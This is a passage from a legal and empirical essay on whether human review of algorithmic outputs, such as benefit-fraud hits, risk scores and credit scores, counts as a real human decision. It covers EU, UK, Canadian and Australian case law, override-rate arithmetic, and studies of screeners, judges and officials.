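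Their concern is plausible, though nobody can test it before ETIAS starts. If officials gradually scrutinise hits less, an office could comply with Article 22 in its first year and breach it in its fifth, even if the software and legislation stayed the same. To detect this, somebody would have to keep measuring how officials treat the hits.

A more basic objection is that many hits involve no evaluation of the person. SCHUFA predicted what OQ would do, but the system that found Daniel Okoro's entry ban retrieved a decision that an Austrian authority had already taken about him. Calling that retrieval a new automated decision seems strained. Other hits do involve evaluation. Software that infers from flight records that a claimant lives abroad is evaluating her location or movements, which the GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes. An ETIAS screening rule is even closer to a credit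 score, because it assesses an applicant using the past behaviour of people who resemble her. Article 22 also covers automated processing "including" profiling, so even a match that involves no profiling isn't automatically outside it.

A confirmed entry ban in ETIAS binds the official and normally determines the outcome by law. Under SCHUFA's reasoning, the regulation that makes the hit binding could also count as the EU law that authorises an automated decision, in which case the dispute would be about whether it gives applicants suitable safeguards. Applicants would have a stronger claim to be heard and to receive information, but would not necessarily get a different result.

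Genicot identifies a practical problem that is worse for public data matching than for credit. Whether a score is a decision depends on what the recipient does with it, and the same score may go to several recipients. Suppose a central body sends identical matches to two councils. The first investigates every match before acting, and the second stops payments on receipt. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the central body has taken automated decisions only about the second council's residents. But it must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know what either council will do. Genicot suggests treating all credit agencies' scores as decisions, and points to American law, which requires disclosure of credit scores however they are later used. A similar duty for public authorities would let people find out how a match was made without first proving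 how much an official relied on it.

The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker when the same authority produces the output and acts on it, because that authority has all the information. Litigation in Austria has tested whether the SCHUFA ruling still applies in that situation.

### The Austrian employment service

The Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), Austria's public employment service, planned to have software estimate each jobseeker's chances from data such as age, sex, citizenship, education, health and employment history. The software put people in the top group if they had at least a 66% chance of finding three months' work within the next seven months, and in the bottom group if they had less than a 25% chance of six months' work within two years. Everyone else went in the middle group, where the AMS wanted to concentrate its expensive training measures. An adviser would see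 the result, discuss it with the jobseeker and make the final decision on the classification.

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021. It considered that the AMS lacked the necessary legislation, and feared that advisers with little time would routinely adopt the computer's result. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December, reasoning that the advisers took the final decision and that the AMS's instructions and training were meant to prevent them from accepting the result uncritically.

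The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA. It held that even if an adviser had the final say, the calculation could itself be an automated decision if the calculated chances played the determining role in assigning a jobseeker to a group. It sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else the advisers would take into account or how far the result would guide them.

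The Austrian ruling therefore extends the reasoning in SCHUFA to a public authority, and to one that does the scoring itself. It also changes what the authority has to prove. Instructions that tell advisers to think for themselves are relevant, but a court needs to know whether advisers follow them. That is hard to establish when a regulator stopped the system before it was fully introduced.

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case concerned the explanation a person can demand and did not change the distinction between automated and human decisions.

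### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital legislation. The new text would list the conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's office in Brussels, criticises this as a move away from the general ban on such decisions.

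"Forbidden unless one of three exceptions applies" and "allowed only if one of three conditions is met" permit the same decisions. The wording could still matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission also wanted to clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. This clarification would help a bank or an online shop much more than a benefit agency, which has to rely on legislation.

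In the Council of the EU, the member states' governments resisted the change of structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's apparent removal from the first compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council presidency's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept a prohibition with limited exemptions, along with the clarification about contracts. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May kept the Commission's proviso that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The presidency's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to these provisions.

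A blocking minority led by Germany and Poland then stopped the text at the end of June, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not*. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies. The dispute has mostly been about when automation is permissible, and the drafts keep the word "solely", so whichever version prevails, people will still argue about what an official must do to take a decision outside Article 22.

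### The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

The UK has put the regulators' idea into legislation. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act also lets a minister make regulations specifying kinds of involvement that do or do not count. Such regulations could greatly reduce uncertainty for authorities, but they could also allow weak review to count.

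The Act also lets organisations take most significant decisions by automated means on any of the usual legal bases except the new "recognised legitimate interests". The stricter rules now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations have more freedom to automate, but they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British authority therefore has less to gain from a nominal reviewer, because having one now spares it only these safeguards rather than a general prohibition.

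The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has explained in more detail what makes human involvement "meaningful". In its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22, it expected reviewers to check the system's recommendation actively rather than apply it routinely, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take additional factors into account. The regulator therefore expected reviewers to do this work as well as have the power to disagree.

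Canada's Federal Court took a much more formal approach in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, had applied for a permit to start a business in Canada installing lifts and escalators, and an immigration officer refused the application. The immigration department had processed it with Chinook, a tool that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet-like format. Haghshenas argued that software had in effect made the decision, and questioned whether the tool was reliable.

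The judge accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. The court's task was to examine whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. The judge wrote that giving the software independent importance would "elevate process over substance", and let the refusal stand.

The idea behind this approach is sensible, because it may not matter whether an officer or a program first produced the reasons if they are sound and the record supports them. A court can quash an unreasonable decision in either case. But a court that reviews the record can miss what the software left out of it. If a tool hides an applicant's business plan or suggests standard wording for refusals, the record may look complete and the reasons plausible. The approach also works badly when the output is itself the evidence.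 In the 2022 case of the two sisters who lost their refugee status, the same court could not assess fairness without considering the photo comparison.

*Haghshenas* is also weak authority for systems that score applicants or flag them as risks, because it concerned Chinook, which the Canadian immigration department says contains no artificial intelligence and makes no recommendations. Outside the courts, Canada's federal government has largely abandoned the distinction between systems that assist an official's judgement and those that replace it. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers both, so an official's signature does not by itself exempt a system. The directive requires departments to assess a system's impact before using it.

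In an Australian case, the absence of human thought harmed a taxpayer, Pintarich, whom a decision would have helped. He owed a large sum in tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter accepting a lump-sum payment of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He paid, but the office later said he still owed more than A$300,000 in interest. An officer had generated the letter by entering details into a template, and had not read it before it went out.

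In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should waive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on.

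Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought that the legal meaning of a decision had to adapt to automation. People must be able to trust what an authority tells them, and the majority's approach lets an authority disown its letter because nobody thought about it. The force of this objection depends on the statute, since some Australian laws, including those on social security and migration, treat certain decisions by a computer as decisions of the responsible official. Without such a provision, a rule meant to ensure that humans decide can release the authority from responsibility for its mistakes.

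### Three tests and one official

These answers reduce to three tests. Under the signature test, applied in *Haghshenas*, a human need only have formally made the decision. *Pintarich* adds only that the human must have reached a conclusion. The power test requires that the human could have decided otherwise, which takes authority, competence and adequate information. This test is central to the EU regulators' guidelines and the British approach, although under both it also matters whether there are signs that the reviewer used that power. The influence test, from SCHUFA and the Austrian case, is whether the system's output actually determined the result.

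Suppose a benefits official receives 100 hits, each suggesting that a claimant has moved abroad. She spends two minutes on each. She approves 99, which stops those claimants' payments, and rejects one because the file shows that the claimant has since come home.

All 100 decisions pass the signature test. They also satisfy *Pintarich*, because she looked at every case and reached a conclusion. The result would be the same if she had approved all 100 in ten minutes, provided she had formed some view on each. A court using this test would then consider her reasons.

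The power test depends on facts that the approval rate does not show, so the same 99 approvals can pass in one office and fail in another. Her one rejection shows that she can reject a hit. If her screen displays payroll records and return journeys, and she only has to check whether either contradicts the hit, two minutes may be enough. If she sees only the departure record, even 20 minutes would not be enough, because she would lack the information to decide differently. And if the law lets her keep paying claimants who have a compelling reason to be away, she has probably not considered all the relevant data in two minutes, unless somebody has already asked them why they left.

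Under the influence test, approving 99 hits out of 100 looks very much like refusing "in almost all cases". The output seems to play the determining role, so the matching itself would be an automated decision, whatever the official thought she was doing. But the same approval rate is equally compatible with excellent review. If only one of the 100 hits was false, she found it. If ten were false, she missed nine, and 90% of the false hits stopped a payment.

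The CJEU relied on the same kind of figure and did not ask how many low-scoring applicants the bank would have refused anyway because of their income or debts. Its version of the influence test can therefore apply to an authority whose hits are nearly all correct and whose officials check them properly. This error is tolerable because the authority would need legislation and would have to explain the matching to claimants, whereas the opposite error leaves the nine people in the second scenario without either protection.

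The tests also give authorities different incentives. An agency can satisfy the signature test by adding a box for the official's name. To satisfy the power test, it has to pay for training, time and access to records, although it may be tempted to describe them in its manuals more than provide them in practice. The influence test is harder to satisfy on paper, but an agency could still manipulate it by requiring officials to reject at least ten hits in every hundred. The output would then no longer decide almost every case, but officials with no other information would be just as likely to reject a correct hit as a false one.

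## What agency records show about corrections and overrides

A reviewer whose manager expects ten rejections in every hundred hits can meet that quota without finding any mistakes. Yet agencies usually count rejections because the software logs them automatically, whereas finding out whether the reviewer or the output was right takes an investigation.

### What an override rate can establish

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, meaning that following them would produce the wrong decision. Reviewers overturn a share c of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones (a different f from the one in the formula for hits). If the decision is a simple yes or no, then:

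override rate = c × e + f × (1 − e)

error rate after review = e − c × e + f × (1 − e)

Review lowers the error rate only if c × e is larger than f × (1 − e), which means more than half of the overrides must be of wrong outputs.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 hits, of which 400 are wrong, and two reviewers each overturn 40 of the 1,000, an override rate of 4%. The careful reviewer overturns only wrong hits and leaves 360 errors. The careless reviewer overturns hits at random, which on average corrects 16 errors and adds 24, leaving 408.

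The override rate does limit how many errors reviewers can have caught. If an audit shows that 40% of hits are wrong, reviewers who overturn 4% of all hits have caught at most a tenth of the errors. But as in the case of the official who approved 99 hits out of 100, a low override rate is strong evidence of poor review only where the error rate is known to be high.

As matching becomes more accurate, reviewers must be better at telling wrong outputs from right ones for their overrides to reduce errors. An official with the same skill may therefore improve the results of a poor system but worsen those of a good one. When 40% of outputs are wrong, overrides reduce errors if reviewers are more than 1.5 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. When 10% are wrong, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely, and when 1% are wrong, more than 99 times.

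The formula counts all errors equally, but an agency may reasonably weigh them differently. Suppose it thinks that stopping an eligible family's income does three times as much harm as continuing to pay an ineligible one. The careless colleague spared 16 eligible families and kept paying 24 ineligible ones. If each wrong payment counts as one unit of harm, the overrides prevented 48 units and caused 24, so by this standard even random overrides did more good than harm.

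### Poland, Catalonia and Spain

Three European systems have become standard examples of rubber-stamping because officials rarely depart from their results. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. According to official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, and reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner, and reportedly keep its risk level in about 95% of cases.

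The Polish figure is so low that it is hard to reconcile with careful review. If even 5% of profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the errors. But no one established how many profiles were wrong, and the statistics may also leave out some disagreement. Counsellors entered the questionnaire answers themselves, so a counsellor who expected a bad result could have changed an answer instead of the profile.

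The Catalan figure concerns the risk level, which is only one factor in whether a prisoner gets leave or parole, so it does not show how often the final decision went against the tool. The tool's accuracy is also hard to check, because a prisoner who stays inside due to a high score cannot reoffend outside.

In Spain, officers may raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it. The 5% therefore includes only cases where the officer thought the tool had underestimated the danger. Later events are also an unreliable test of whether the risk level was right, because a woman with a high risk level gets more protection. If nobody attacks her, the assessment may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

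Records of high override rates also lack this information. European passenger data units, for example, discard a large share of hits, but no published figure shows how many of those hits were correct.

An agency could fill the gap by investigating two random samples, one of hits that reviewers followed and one of hits that they overturned. Suppose reviewers overturned 400 of 10,000 hits. The agency investigates 200 of these and finds that 150 of the hits were wrong, which suggests 300 good overrides and 100 bad ones. It also investigates 200 of the 9,600 hits that reviewers followed and finds 40 wrong, which suggests 1,920 missed errors. The original output then contained about 2,220 errors, of which reviewers caught 14%. They also overturned 1.3% of the correct hits. Review reduced the number of errors by 200, a small improvement.

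Outsiders may struggle to find out whether a review even took place. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* describes how Public Law Project, a British legal charity, made freedom of information requests from 2020 to 2022 about the Home Office's tool for detecting sham marriages. An equality assessment it obtained seemed to indicate that officials did not manually review every case the tool marked red before an investigation. In early 2023, in correspondence before possible legal action, the Home Office said that this review had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021". By then the tool used six criteria instead of eight, so an override rate from 2020 would have applied to a different system.

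### Why an override rate changes

The trend in an agency's override rate can be misleading, even when the agency publishes several years of data. The US immigration agency ICE uses a risk assessment tool to help officers decide whether to detain people. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year, and that the rate fell to 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014.

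The override rate may have fallen because the tool moved towards what officers already wanted, rather than because officers grew more trusting or lazier. *Punishing with Impunity*, a study of ICE records, found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time. It also found that officers' punitive use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above. An agency can lower its override rate by making the tool's output agree with its staff, whether or not decisions improve.

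In 2017 ICE abruptly changed the tool again, which allowed Hausman (2025) to measure the change's effect in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*. The tool had been able to recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but after the change it never recommended release. Officers' release decisions fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. The people being assessed had not suddenly become more dangerous, so about half of the releases had depended on the recommendation. This is close to a direct measurement of decisional value, because it shows how decisions changed when the tool's output did.

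Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who still wanted to release someone. In *Risk Assessment as Policy*, Hausman describes officers as almost completely unwilling to override a detention recommendation in favour of release, and suggests that they may lack the independence to do so. If so, telling officers about automation bias would achieve little.

Workload and scarce resources can affect overrides too. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. It reconstructed a baseline rule from past assignments and counted departures from that rule as overrides. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had recently become free. They overrode the rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year.

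Pokharel and colleagues explain part of this with a model in which a caseworker can use only a limited number of overrides. Suppose she has one override left and two cases to come. She should use it on the first case only if the benefit is at least as large as what she can expect from saving it for the second. If the second case has an even chance of offering a benefit of ten or nothing, the expected benefit is five. She should then leave a mistake in the first case uncorrected if correcting it would bring a benefit of four, even though she has recognised it. Staffing and intake schedules may also explain the Monday peak. Whatever the cause, an override rate that follows vacancies and the calendar is a poor measure of how many errors officials have noticed.

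### Screeners who saw the wrong score

Researchers had a rare chance to observe how officials handled outputs known to be wrong in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff at the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care is 18 or higher, the tool flags the report for investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

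For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses data on 11,802 reports to compare screeners' decisions with the scores they should have seen.

Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of wrong ones. They did distinguish wrong flags from right ones, but not by much. For review to reduce errors, more than half of the overrides had to fall on wrong flags, which means at least 18 of the 34 overrides in every 100 flags. Since screeners overrode only 43% of wrong flags, more than 40 of every 100 flags would have had to be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the errors as often mild and most displayed scores as right or nearly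 right, so wrong flags were probably much rarer than that.

Judged against the correctly calculated flag, the overrides probably added more errors than they removed. But that standard is too strict, because a correct flag means that the predicted risk is high, and a screener may still have good reasons not to investigate, such as a recent visit to the same family. The figures show that screeners noticed some wrong flags, but not whether their overrides as a whole made children safer.

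The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When they investigated, the county opened a case in more than half of the underestimated reports and in 15% of the others. According to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), the investigators who visit families do not see the score. The investigators' findings therefore suggest that screeners had recognised risks that the displayed score missed.

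Screeners could do this because they had listened to the call and could open the county's records, including the entries the tool misread as zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which of these mattered most, and they ask whether staff hired later would do as well.

Screeners were less successful when the displayed score was too high. Outside the top band of scores, they investigated overestimated reports about as often as correctly scored ones. This matters for benefit matching because a false hit also overstates the case against a claimant. The Allegheny screeners' clearest success was noticing danger that the score had missed, and an officer who reviews only hits cannot do this.

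### Who reduced the racial gap?

Two studies of the same county appear to contradict each other about race. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) reported in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that workers narrowed a racial gap the tool would have created, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed one that workers had created.

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a simulation in which the county simply followed the score. Shortly before publication the county told them that their data contained errors, including several identities for the same child. They repeated the analysis with corrected data in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. The shares of children whom the county investigated, or would have investigated, were as follows:

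| Decision-maker | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers who used the tool produced a much smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone. But their gap was almost the same as before the tool arrived, so they may have limited its effect largely by continuing to decide as they always had. The tool-only result comes from a simulation, and the county has never used the tool to decide without a human.

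The correction also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original data, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and workers using it were correct for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Both figures for workers measure their accuracy against the outcomes the tool predicts, but workers told the researchers they were trying to achieve something else.

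Rittenhouse and colleagues compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only White children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The reduction was largest (6.0 points) among the highest-risk reports. For these, the screen usually recommends an investigation by default, and a screener who departs from that default has to justify the decision to a supervisor.

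The two results are compatible because one compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with workers who had no tool. A default that makes overrides harder can make human decisions more consistent in the cases it covers, even though following the score in every case would have widened the gap.

Outcomes also improved after the tool was introduced. When a screener closes a report and the child enters foster care within six months, that suggests the screener missed a serious risk. Such cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports about White children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of reports about Black children. Investigations that substantiated no allegation also became less common for both groups. But these figures compare outcomes before and after the tool's introduction, so they cannot establish whether individual overrides were good. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan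 also helped develop the tool. The overall racial gap widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

A randomised trial in Colorado provides better evidence that officials can add something to a score. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report on 4,681 cases handled by teams of child protection workers, who had access to a similar tool for a randomly selected group of cases and not for the rest. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the tool group, although teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups.

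The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them effort in piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills rely on simulations to conclude that workers with the tool probably outperformed the algorithm alone. The workers received only a score, without a recommendation to accept or reject. An agency that judged them by how often they agreed with the algorithm would have missed the improvement.

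### Judges and risk scores

American judges receive scores that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and many depart from the accompanying recommendations. In Virginia, a risk assessment recommended which offenders judges should divert from prison. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that, in a study of that system, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert and 27% of recommendations against diversion.

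That study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment. Judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests that they were pursuing other aims. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, reports that judges were more lenient than recommended towards some offenders according to their age, marital status or employment, and imposed longer sentences on Black offenders. In a simulation, following the recommendations strictly would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges' departures made things worse therefore depends on how much additional crime is acceptable in exchange for less imprisonment. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have behaved like released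 people with the same score.

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate, because the law in many places allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But if a judge detains somebody whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using cases from a large city on the US East Coast, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would detain, and how those people behave provides evidence about similar people who were detained.

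The study then compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the study compares them with the 80% to whom the algorithm assigns the lowest risk. A judge who only prefers to release more people than the algorithm's designers did gets the same result as the algorithm. Her result differs only if she releases different people, and it is better if she predicts misconduct better.

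On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants with similar records. Override rates therefore did not distinguish good judges from bad ones in real courts, just as they did not distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones in the worked example. Years of experience did not distinguish the judges either. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance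 abuse and financial resources. Weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

A randomised trial of another bail tool found that access to it made no significant difference to errors about reoffending. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the court followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time. A later analysis found that the algorithm alone would have made more mistakes than the judge and imposed cash bail too often. Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge. Even so, it shows that overrides cannot be assumed to do as much harm elsewhere as they did in the East Coast city, where the algorithm was better than most of the judges.

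Judges who often depart from recommendations are still influenced by them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation can change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who releases someone dangerous can point to the recommendation. But Albright also found that judges did not all follow the recommendations equally, and that the gap between Black and White defendants with identical scores increased.

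### From courts to benefit offices

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too much on these tools, and report that the Virginia tool's influence declined over time. Judges are more independent than administrators, however, and so less likely to ratify a tool's recommendation. The findings therefore offer little reassurance about an immigration officer whose supervisor can reverse a release, or a benefits officer with a daily target.

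Judges also have a different task from benefits officers. A bail judge has to predict whether a defendant will appear in court next month. A benefits officer who receives a hit usually has to establish something that has already happened, such as whether the claimant came home in March, and a payroll record or ferry ticket may settle it. The poor results of judges are therefore weak evidence that officials would be bad at verification. Those results are more relevant to screening rules, which require an official to judge the risk that a person poses, and to the individual assessment of a correct hit.

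Officials have corrected a machine's outputs when they had information that the machine lacked or had misread, and when they could act on it. The hotline screeners in Allegheny had the original records and the authority to open an investigation. The best bail judges had relevant facts about defendants and knew which facts mattered.

The clearest evidence that officials ratify recommendations comes from ICE, where release decisions halved after the agency removed the release recommendation. The Polish job centres may be another example, but the evidence is circumstantial without an error rate. An official made the decision in both systems, but neither system's records indicate that this protected many people from a wrong output.

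Officials have made decisions worse when they replaced a fairly good prediction with their own impressions. Most of the bail judges did this even though they had full authority to decide otherwise and additional information about the defendant. They would have passed a legal test of whether the human had the power to change the result, but defendants and the public would have been better off if most of them had used that power less.

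## What experiments show about officials and machine advice

The bail study could distinguish good overrides from bad ones only because courts in that city assigned cases to judges more or less at random. An experimenter creates such a comparison on purpose. She knows which outputs are wrong because she chose them, and she can give the same file to other officials with a different output or with none, which provides a comparison group that agency records can't.

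### Three failures that look alike in the records

In an invented experiment, researchers put Ana Reis's case to 300 benefits officers. The file contains an April receipt from a dentist near her home, so a careful reader would doubt that she has been abroad since March. A hundred officers see only the file, and five of them stop the payment. Another hundred also see the border hit, and 35 stop it. The last hundred see a note from a colleague who believes Reis has left, and 35 stop it.

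Officials make 30 more wrongful stops in every hundred cases when they see the hit than when they see the file alone, but no more than when they see the colleague's note. Researchers have used both comparisons to look for automation bias. Comparing the hit with the file alone measures the harm that a wrong output does, while comparing it with the note isolates what the machine adds to people's general readiness to take advice.

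To detect selective adherence, the researchers would repeat the test with a claimant whom officers are more inclined to suspect, and check whether a hit raises the rate of stopped payments more for her than for Reis. A higher rate alone would not prove selective adherence, because officers might stop her payments more often even without a hit.

Officials can also reject correct advice. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people discount the advice because it comes from a machine. An agency's log would record the rejection as an override, just as it would record the correction of a wrong output.

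Some experiments compare each participant's decisions before and after advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people from the United States Military Academy and the general public decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The advice comes from an "AI" or a human analyst, and the researchers randomise whether it is right. Because they record both decisions, they can distinguish people who abandon a right answer from people who keep a wrong one.

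### Deference to machines or to advice in general

In a 2023 paper, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic with human advice in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 participants made a decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment produced no evidence of automation bias.

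The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was no stronger for the algorithm's predictions than for the expert's.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, there was again no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both participants and timing, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Civil servants who had just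 followed the scandal may also have guessed which answers would be seen as good.

These results count against the idea that officials trust a computer more than a person. They count much less against the doctrine of decisional value. A participant who follows the algorithm and the expert equally often shows no automation bias on this comparison, but the advice may still have settled her decision. The results weaken Demková's "output obsession" as an explanation, but the other causes she gives, such as opacity and time pressure, do not require any special faith in machines.

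In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers were similarly selective, trusting and following recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

An officer who follows advice she already agrees with is hardly deferring to it. But she is also poor at catching errors, because she will reject a wrong recommendation only if it looks wrong to her. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' discretion may correct faulty recommendations, but that it also limits how far a fair system can be expected to correct the officers' own biases.

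### Reviewers who know no more than the machine

Green and Chen reported in 2019 that lay people could not judge how good a risk score was. Their participants, recruited online, predicted how defendants and loan applicants would behave. The participants did not rely on the score more when it performed better, and they responded to it differently depending on the race of the person they were assessing.

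*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested whether people at least intervene when an output is badly wrong. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how 20 American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each pupil, they saw a short profile and a recommended answer from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose nearly identical recommendations from the two sources and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the recommendation, while the other could change it.

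People who could change the prediction they were given did so in 63% of cases, which is far from rubber-stamping. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, against 17.4 in the group that could change nothing. They were as likely to change a model's prediction as a person's, but when they did, they moved further from the person's.

Most worryingly, participants adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, those that missed by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. When they did adjust, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

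That conclusion is fair for this task, but the monitors had very little information with which to catch the model's errors. They saw the same profile as the model. A recommendation was badly wrong when a pupil did much better or worse than the profile suggested, and nothing on the screen showed when this had happened. The monitors were therefore more like an officer who rereads Reis's departure record than one who telephones her.

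### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on a larger scale in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose did well.

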